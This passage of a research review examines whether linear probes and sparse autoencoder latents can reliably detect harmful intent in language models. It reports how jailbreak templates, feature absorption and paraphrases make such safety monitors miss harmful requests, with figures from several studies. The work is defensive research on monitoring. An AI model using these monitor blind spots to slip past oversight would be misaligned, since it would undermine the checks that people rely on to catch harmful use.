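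Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and expect that models may encode harmfulness in other ways too. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies with the kind of harm. When they computed a separate direction for each risk category in Qwen2, the one for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the others. The corresponding refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

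### Jailbreaks that a last-token probe misses

Plain requests are easier for a probe to classify than jailbreaks. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on held-out harmful requests from the SorryBench collection, both in plain form and wrapped in jailbreak templates. The probes read only the last token and were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, without any jailbreaks.

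| Share of prompts that the probe flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes caught at least 96% of plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, so they worked on unfamiliar sources. Wrapping the requests made the probes miss more of them. A lower threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

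Doda suspects that the probes rely on a shortcut, catching a jailbreak only if its last-token activation still resembles that of a plain harmful request. These probes first reduce the activation to 64 weighted sums, so they can respond only to directions that those sums cover. Doda measured what share of the squared length of various directions fell within this range. The share was 9.0–12.6% for the average difference between plain harmful and harmless training prompts, and 2.4–3.5% for the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. A random direction would have a share of about 1.6%, since activations in these models have 4,096 numbers. The missed jailbreaks therefore differ from harmless prompts mostly in ways that the probes barely respond to.

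Increasing the probes' capacity to 1,024 weighted sums raised the share of wrapped requests caught from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo. A likely reason is that training on plain prompts did not push the probes to use the other directions, even when they had room for them.

Doda also shows that, within the probe's range, the difference between caught and missed jailbreaks is similar to the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. This is weaker evidence for a shortcut. A jailbreak counts as caught when the probe flags it, so caught jailbreaks will score higher along the probe's learned direction almost by definition.

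The work on refusal suggests that the shortcut might be detecting an upcoming refusal. Models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, so a probe trained on such prompts at the last token can score well this way. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harm signal at the end of the instruction remains. A probe that had learned to detect refusal would miss those jailbreaks. Doda did not test this explanation directly.

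Doda found the original harmful request word for word in 279 missed jailbreaks. The probe gave a high score somewhere in every one of these requests, but a low score at the prompt's last token. However, the highest score over all tokens also exceeded the threshold for every XSTest prompt, so a high score at some token is weak evidence that the probe recognised a harmful request.

A better method uses the whole sequence of activations. Doda compressed each token's activation to 64 numbers and fitted two statistical models of how these change from token to token, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless ones. A prompt's score measures how much better the first model predicts its sequence than the second does. Trained on the same plain prompts as the probes, this method caught 97–98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6–15% of XSTest prompts. But the harmless test prompts had no jailbreak templates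 around them, so the method may partly be detecting the templates. Testing it on harmless requests inside the same templates would show how much the templates affect the scores.

These failures show that linear probes do not yet reliably detect harmful intent in general. They are consistent with Google DeepMind's AUROC of 0.999, because its probe was trained on four kinds of jailbreak and on harmless rewrites of dangerous text.

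### What a probe reads and what the output depends on

A probe can also work well while combining information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to break down such a probe. They studied truth instead of harm, but used the same chat model as Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemma 2 9B, and the same layer, 20. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. A probe direction w separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

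The researchers ranked the 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. The first ranking used |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely latent i's direction, dᵢ, matches the probe direction, w. The second used a gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" would change if the latent changed slightly. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, and the overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 latents. This overlap is low but far above chance, which would give fewer than one shared latent between lists of 100.

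Next, they removed groups of latents by subtracting their contributions from the activation, and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 54 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of the answers. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it.

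The contrast is smaller when the groups are the same size and the test statements are new. Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested 28 from each group on the other half. The shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers, the probe-only latents 8.5% and the random ones 1.0%. A comparison of groups of 16 latents is more informative about why the groups differ.

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
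|---|---|---|
| 16 latents chosen by match with the probe and by activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 latents high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 latents that best match the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe's direction does affect the model's output. The problem was identifying which latents carried that effect. A latent's contribution to a probe's score, zᵢ(w·dᵢ), depends partly on how active the latent is. The first ranking didn't include activity, so it could rank latents highly that match the probe closely but are seldom active. When the researchers took activity into account, 16 latents had nearly the same effect as the whole direction.

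We therefore can't conclude that probes find only things the model ignores. But the descriptions of the latents closest to a probe's direction will often give a wrong account of what the model is doing. Gradients did no better on their own.

The flips also do not show that the researchers had found a mechanism for lying, because removing the latents pushed the model towards "False" whether or not that was right. In one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The main results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task with two possible answers. Harmful intent could behave differently, particularly if it is spread over more directions than truth is.

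### Decodable, used and unique

Information is decodable if some rule can recover it from a model's activations. Harmful intent is clearly decodable, at least when the request is presented in a familiar way. This doesn't require a large model.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the concept. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts a direction as controlling a behaviour if adding the direction induces the behaviour and removing it suppresses the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues nearly meet both conditions for judgements of harm, since adding their direction made models call harmless requests harmful and subtracting it made them call harmful requests harmless. Their evidence is weaker for refusals in ordinary conversation. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, adding the harm direction produced far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction, so a judgement of harm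 may be only one of several things that lead to a refusal.

Neither property implies that the direction is unique, and for harmful intent it probably isn't. The best direction changes with the token, the pooling method, the kind of harm and sometimes with further training. A linear probe can tolerate this variation better than an SAE latent can. If each category of harm has its own direction and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.6, their average has a cosine of at least √0.6, about 0.77, with each of them. A probe along the average then keeps more than three quarters of the separation in every category, even though it doesn't exactly match any category's direction.

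An SAE has to reconstruct the activations, and the same average is much worse for this purpose. With many categories, a single latent along that average would leave about 40% of each category's squared length unexplained. If the categories are common enough in the training text, separate latents for violence, fraud, weapons and so on will give a lower loss. Such an SAE could describe the model accurately and still have no latent for harmful intent.

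This would help explain why single latents failed in Google DeepMind's test while larger sets did better, but not why even a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction did worse on unfamiliar prompts.

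## First-letter latents: how training splits and hides a concept

An SAE can miss instances of a concept even when the model represents it along a single direction. To measure this, researchers need to know for every token whether the concept is present, which rules out harmful intent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used the first letter of a word instead.

The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete in the same way. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was closest to it. Choosing the latent by k-sparse probing with k = 1 gave nearly identical results. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

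No SAE matched the linear probes, and the kind of mistake depended on L0. Latents in low-L0 SAEs rarely activated on words with the wrong first letter but missed many words with the right one. Latents in high-L0 SAEs missed few words with the right first letter but often activated on words with the wrong one.

One latent at layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". Instead, a second latent activated, one specific to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent usually was on S words, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the first latent usually did.

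Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent. When they removed the S component from the latent's direction beforehand, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So a latent that most people would label "the word short" also contained the information that the word begins with S, which they call absorption.

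### Why training prefers the gap

Absorption follows from the training loss. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **t** the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An S word with no latent of its own has the activation **s**, and "short" has the activation **s** + **t**. An SAE with two latents can exactly reconstruct both activations in two ways.

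| | Direction of latent 1 | Direction of latent 2 | Values on other S words | Values on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | **s** | **t** | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorption | **s** | **s** + **t** | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The reconstruction error is zero with or without absorption, but absorption needs only one active latent on "short" instead of two. Latent 1 stays inactive on "short" because its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with **s** − **t**, which is 1 on other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

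Chanin and colleagues prove that partial steps towards absorption also pay off. Let latent 2 have the direction **t** + δ**s** and let latent 1 read along **s** − δ**t**, with δ between 0 (separate latents) and 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is exact for every δ. If "short" makes up a share p of tokens and other S words a share q, the average sum of the two latents is

$$p\,(2-\delta) + q$$

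This falls steadily as δ rises, so training moves towards full absorption. Some SAEs fix every direction at length 1, which would raise latent 2's value on "short" to √2, or about 1.41, still less than the total of 2 for separate latents.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 tokens start with S and that ten of those are "short". If a general latent is active on all 1,000 and a separate latent is active on "short", the two have 1,010 activations in total. With absorption, the general latent is not active on "short", so the total is 1,000. This saves only ten activations, but reconstruction is no worse. Every further S word that gets its own latent can create another gap in the general one. If such words made up 600 of the 1,000 tokens, the general latent would be active on only 400, and the examples that activate it most would still all be words starting with S.

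Absorption hides a concept from a probe limited to a few latents, but the full reconstruction still contains **s** on the word "short". Absorption could therefore help explain why sparse probes did poorly on harmful intent, but not why Google DeepMind's reconstructions were missing information.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the argument on artificial activations with four known concepts. An SAE with four latents recovered all the concepts when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only together with another, more general one, the latent for the general concept became inactive wherever the latent for the specific concept was active. A similar experiment with a type of TopK SAE also produced absorption, although such SAEs have no penalty on the size of latent activations. They limit the number of active latents instead, so using one fewer for a concept leaves another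 available to reconstruct something else.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the linear probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for their first letter. They then estimated how much each active latent contributed to the model's preference for the right letter. A word counted as a case of absorption if one latent contributed far more than any other and that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified words that were cases of absorption.

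This measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the main latent is still weakly active. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. After that, the model has already copied the letter to the token where it will answer, so changing latents at the original word has little effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used the same method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and measured a rate of 0.49 for a TopK-type SAE with an L0 of 40.

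Absorption may also matter for controlling the model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by zeroing the latent for a word's first letter and activating the latent for another letter. This often worked with the best SAEs, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing a latent has no effect on words where it is already inactive.

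### An illustration with harmful requests

*A is for Absorption* tests only spelling, so the following example about harm is hypothetical. Suppose an SAE has a general latent for harmful requests and a specific one for requests for instructions on making explosives. Every such request is harmful, just as every instance of "short" starts with S. Training could then add the harm direction to the explosives latent and leave the general latent inactive on these requests.

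Someone checking the general latent would see requests about fraud, poison and harassment, and reasonably label it "harmful requests". But a monitor that relied on it would miss requests about bombs. The requests it missed would tend to be common kinds of harmful request, because those are the most likely to get their own latents.

A latent for the topic of explosives would fit this pattern less neatly, since texts on mining and military history also mention explosives. Chanin and colleagues tested a looser relationship on artificial data, where the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then had a value of 1.00 when its concept occurred alone and 0.67 when both occurred. Such partial absorption would lower a monitor's scores for particular kinds of request, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would miss them but one with a threshold of 0.5 would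 not.

A k-sparse probe could close the gap by including the explosives latent, but only if its training prompts contained enough requests about explosives to make that latent worth choosing.

### Splitting, and whether there is a right size

Splitting leaves several narrower latents and no general one. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Adding the second latent to a probe raised its F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. They don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem, because the narrower latents are easy to find. A concept split across dozens of latents would be harder to reassemble.

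*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether a larger SAE comes closer to a complete list of the model's concepts. The paper defines canonical units as a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. It compares SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and also uses two Gemma Scope SAEs.

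Stitching adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it increases the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE counts it twice. Sorting latents by how similar each one's direction is to the closest direction in the smaller SAE avoids testing every combination.

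Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of these 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on text where that latent was active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and someone who searched it for a "make sure" latent would wrongly conclude that the model had no such concept.

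Many of the other latents were finer versions of ones in the smaller SAE, but some resembled several of its latents at once. The sparsity penalty can explain these combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but two must be active each time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active. An SAE with enough latents will therefore tend to learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

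To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE rebuilt the direction of each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents from about four of its own 2,304 units. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E unit looks just like first-letter absorption.

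The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these combinations miss much of what the latents represent. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This supports the breakdowns, but the question is not very hard when Einstein is one of the options. The study covers only two fairly small models and no SAEs with millions of latents.

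Training a large enough SAE and looking for a concept's latent may not settle whether the model has that concept. A small SAE might have a latent for violence but none for nerve agents, while a large one might have latents for several nerve agents and a violence latent that misses many examples of violence. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

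### Hundreds of latents for one kind of content

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how far training can divide safety-related concepts. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model, using queries and responses about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. To find relevant latents, they had a language model remove the sensitive concept from each query, changing as little else as possible. They kept the latents that were active mainly on the original queries and had another language model describe them.

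Across five layers, they labelled 309 latents as related to pornography, or about 62 per layer, and 1,758 for all four subjects combined. The descriptions are often very narrow, such as the web addresses of adult sites, slang for sex workers, content ratings or the titles of adult material in Chinese. The training data probably encouraged this, because an SAE trained on a lot of such material lowers its training loss more by giving each variety its own latent.

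The number of safety latents also depends heavily on the SAE's settings. Weng and colleagues trained several TopK SAEs on the output of the same part of layer 17, changing only how many latents could be active on each token.

| Latents allowed per token | Reconstruction error | Latents labelled as safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
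| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with by far the best reconstruction had no latents that met the criteria. A count of 1,160 therefore depends on the SAE as much as on the model.

Weng and colleagues treat more latents and finer descriptions as a success, which makes sense for exploring what a model represents but may be a failure for isolating a concept. A moderator who wants a single latent for pornographic content gets hundreds that each cover part of it, and has to notice any that are missing. The descriptions are also only a rough guide. For the SAE with 1,160 safety latents, a language model used them to predict where the latents would be active, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.29 with the real activity. The latents also concern subject matter rather than intent, so a request to block adult websites could activate the web-address latents as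 strongly as a request to find such sites.

### Nested SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective to protect general latents. They call the result a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. Theirs had 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest containing the first 2,048. Each group has to rebuild the activation on its own, and training adds up the errors of all five:

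$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert^2$$

Here ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The published loss also has a term that keeps latents from going unused.

This discourages absorption. If the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is in a larger one, the smallest group has to reconstruct **s** + **t** on the word "short" without the "short" latent. When the S latent is active, only **t** is missing and the squared error is 1. When it is inactive, both directions are missing and the error is 2. In an ordinary SAE, leaving the S latent inactive on "short" saved an active latent without increasing the error, but here it increases the smallest group's error.

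At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary one. It needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption results from the training objective and is not a fundamental limit of SAEs.

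The evidence is strong for first letters, but the experiments did not test harmful content. The probing tasks covered professions, sentiment, languages, programming code and news. The design protects a general latent only if it belongs to a smaller group than the specific ones, and harmful requests may be too rare in the training text for their general latent to be placed in a smaller group. If it ended up in the largest group along with the latents for explosives and fraud, nothing in the loss would stop them from absorbing it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not ensure the same latents appear in every training run.

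### Choosing how many latents are active

Another fix is to keep the ordinary design but choose L0 more carefully. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes up concepts that tend to occur together. Suppose only one latent can be active, and concept B is present half the time that concept A is. A latent for A alone leaves a squared error of 1 whenever B is present, or 0.5 on average. If the latent's direction also includes half of B, the error is 0.25 whether B is present or not. Training therefore favors this mixture, although it represents neither concept correctly.

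One test used artificial activations with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every concept. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE given the true directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have favored the incorrect SAE. Too high an L0 also mixed concepts but left many latents intact, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent.

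Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it by training SAEs at several L0s and choosing the one at which the latents overlap least on average. Mixed latents overlap more because they share components and therefore point in more similar directions. The method found the correct L0 on artificial data. On Gemma 2 2B, its estimate agreed with the L0 at which sparse probes did best on Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

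They did not test the method on harmful intent, and Weng and colleagues' results suggest that it might give a poor L0 (the number of latents active per token) for safety concepts. In Weng and colleagues' SAEs, the overlap between latents was smallest at an L0 of about 500, but the number of safety latents was highest at 200. Some of the extra latents at 200 may result from splitting, so these results don't clearly contradict the method. There may also be no single best L0. In the first-letter experiments, latents for rare letters such as Z worked best at the lowest L0, while those for other letters worked best at around 30 to 50.

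### When a paraphrase turns a latent off

Raising L0 in TopK SAEs can lower a latent's sensitivity, according to Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They measured sensitivity as the chance that a latent stays active when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning. Sensitivity matters for a monitor because people can ask for the same harmful thing in many ways.

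Experiments on GPT-2 varied the number of latents and the number, k, allowed to be active. Among rare latents, defined as those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. The total number of latents made little difference, and reconstruction improved as k rose.

The cause appears to be the cutoff, since a latent that barely makes the top k can drop out after a slight change in wording. In one example, a latent ranked 128th, the last place within the cutoff, fell to 155th when the sentence was paraphrased. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Some of these losses may be harmless, because a latent that stands for a particular word should become inactive when that word is gone.

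To make latents more stable, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on pairs of paraphrases. They added a penalty whenever a latent was active on the original text but its activation on the paraphrase was not clearly higher than those of the latents just below the cutoff. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555. Sensitivity rose by only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5 1.5B and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

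Huang and colleagues did not test harm-related concepts, and they leave open whether the latents that drop out represent concepts people would recognise. The result on Gemma 2 9B is discouraging because Google DeepMind used the chat version of that model. But the Gemma Scope SAEs use a separate threshold for each latent, so a latent can't drop out merely because others activate more strongly. A change of wording can still turn a latent off, as happened to the living-room latent in French.

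## Random dictionaries and what SAE quality scores measure

A defender of SAEs could argue that Google DeepMind's were not good enough, and that better ones would isolate harmful intent. Evaluating that argument requires a way to measure how good an SAE is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four common quality scores by checking whether SAEs with random parts also score well.

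- Reconstruction is the share of variance in the activations that the SAE explains.
- Automated interpretation uses one language model to describe a latent and another to predict from the description which of 100 texts activate it. The score is the accuracy of the predictions.
- Sparse probing is the accuracy of a k-sparse probe, usually with k = 1, on labelled tasks such as recognising a profession.
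- Causal editing transfers latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and preserving the second.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of ordinary SAEs. In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' decoder directions are random and fixed, while the encoder is trained freely. In the frozen-encoder version, what each latent responds to is random, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, the encoder is trained freely and the decoder directions start out random, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

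These are the results for a TopK-type SAE with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

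On automated interpretation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the SAEs with the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline does well on all four. Across two models and several layers and designs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs per variant, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines match the SAEs.

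An SAE can also score nearly 0.5 on causal editing while failing on other measures. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and probed no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. This is probably because an SAE can get about half marks by leaving every fact unchanged. Trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on this model and on a later layer of Gemma, so it means little that the frozen ones came close there.

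In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds and found that single-run differences below 0.035 on single-latent probing are unreliable. The trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder is 0.029. Averaging three runs reduces the noise, but this gap is still too small to show whether training matters. The corresponding threshold was only 0.004 on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, so testing frozen SAEs on those tasks would be much more informative.

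### How a random latent can look meaningful

The soft-frozen SAE's good results don't show that random latents are readable, because training can move its latents much closer to concepts than random directions typically are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 with any particular concept. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach a cosine of about √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a concept. A typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.02 with a concept.

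The frozen encoder is a better test of this, and a rough calculation shows why some of its latents are readable. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to a given concept has a cosine of about 0.1 with it. Suppose the concept is dates, and a date adds a vector half as long as the rest of the activation. The rest of the activation varies along a random direction with a standard deviation of about 1/48 of its length (48 is the square root of 2,304). A date then raises the closest latent's reading by about 0.1 × 0.5 × 48 = 2.4 standard deviations.

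With an L0 of 160, an average latent is active on one token in 460. If the threshold is set so that one in 460 non-date tokens exceeds it, about a third of dates will exceed it too. If 1% of tokens are dates, about 60% of the tokens that activate the latent will be dates. A person would reasonably label it "dates", although it misses two thirds of them. If a concept's vector is only a tenth as long as the rest of the activation, the closest latent would be active about four times as often on tokens with the concept as on other tokens, which is too small a difference for a clear label.

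Automated interpretation barely penalises a latent for missing examples of its concept. Korznikov and colleagues' version uses 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random texts that don't. If one text in 1,000 contains a harmful request, the 50 random texts will include one only about 5% of the time. A latent could therefore miss most harmful requests and still score well.

These results don't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing. If a bad SAE can pass a test, passing is weak evidence that an SAE is good, but not evidence that it is bad. The frozen SAEs are also only partly random, since the frozen-decoder version still has a trained encoder with about 170 million weights. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

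### Recovering known concepts

Their test on artificial data is more direct evidence that SAEs can miss concepts. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A related design, BatchTopK, recovered three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

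When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This is discouraging for finding a rare concept like harmful intent. However, the artificial activations are unusually crowded, with one concept present for every five dimensions, compared with one active latent for every 14 dimensions in the Gemma SAEs.

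Good probing results don't guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions either. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations and tested whether probes on 16 latents could detect single known concepts that the SAEs had room to learn. Accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, but the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Whether better reconstruction helps

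*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably bring better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the best designs but did better on single-latent probing, causal editing and absorption.

Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved both reconstruction and automated interpretation. But it made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without helping us understand them. In the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents could devote one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, but we couldn't use its latents to learn which concepts the activations share.

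Karvonen and colleagues also introduced two measures of how well SAEs separate concepts, but Chanin advises against using either. Scores on one got worse as SAEs trained. On the other, an SAE with the true directions and exactly correct activations scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The results on probing, editing and absorption don't depend on these two measures, so they are still evidence against relying on reconstruction.

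### Whether readable SAEs steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, 2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models. They compared each SAE's average automated-interpretation score with how well its latents steered the model, as measured by the *AxBench* steering score. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) was 0.298. If we ignore ties, the SAE with the higher interpretation score in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, whereas unrelated scores would give 50%.

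Many latents steer poorly, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using latents that, when amplified, strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score on each model, but the correlation fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Automated interpretation is therefore a poor guide to choosing an SAE for steering. Because the study compares averages for whole SAEs, it doesn't show whether the more readable latents within one SAE steer better than the rest.

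### "Reasoning" latents that follow words

A description can also name the wrong concept even when it predicts a latent's activity on typical texts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Other researchers had interpreted such latents as representing reasoning, but they could instead be responding to words that are characteristic of written reasoning, such as "wait" and "therefore".

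The sparsity penalty can make an SAE capture words such as "wait" but miss the reasoning. Suppose that "wait" always adds 1 along a single direction, while the reasoning adds a vector of the same length spread over 100 directions, in a different mixture each time. Each of the 100 directions then gets about 0.1. The penalty lowers each latent's best value by λ/2, though not below zero, so with λ = 1 the "wait" latent has a value of 0.5 and the other 100 are zero. Unlike absorption, this doesn't require a more specific latent to take over the concept.

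Ma and colleagues selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In their first test, they took the words and short phrases that most activated each latent and inserted a few into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects and come from whichever of several insertion methods worked best. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of latents showed a large effect.

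The second test covered 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted words. A language model guessed what pattern each latent responded to and wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning that had most activated the latent. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the latent at more than half the latent's maximum activation on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted as a miss if it activated the latent at less than 5% of that maximum. The language model had up to ten rounds to find three false alarms and three misses.

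Ma and colleagues judged that none of the 248 latents represented reasoning. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". This is good evidence against labeling the latents as reasoning features, but a search that continues until it finds failures might find them in almost any detector. Running the same search against a linear probe would show how much worse the latents are than the probe. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents.

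### Testing a latent labelled "harmful intent"

Researchers would apply the insertion test to a supposed harmful-intent latent by finding the words that most activate it in harmful prompts and using them in harmless requests. Natural sentences, such as a question about how a museum preserves an old bomb, would be better than randomly inserted words. Google DeepMind's harmless rewrites are already a demanding version of this test because they keep the whole dangerous text.

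For the paraphrase test, researchers would remove those words from harmful requests without changing what the user wants. A request for a bomb might become a request for a device that could bring down a building. Someone who hasn't seen the latent's activations should confirm that each reworded request is still harmful.

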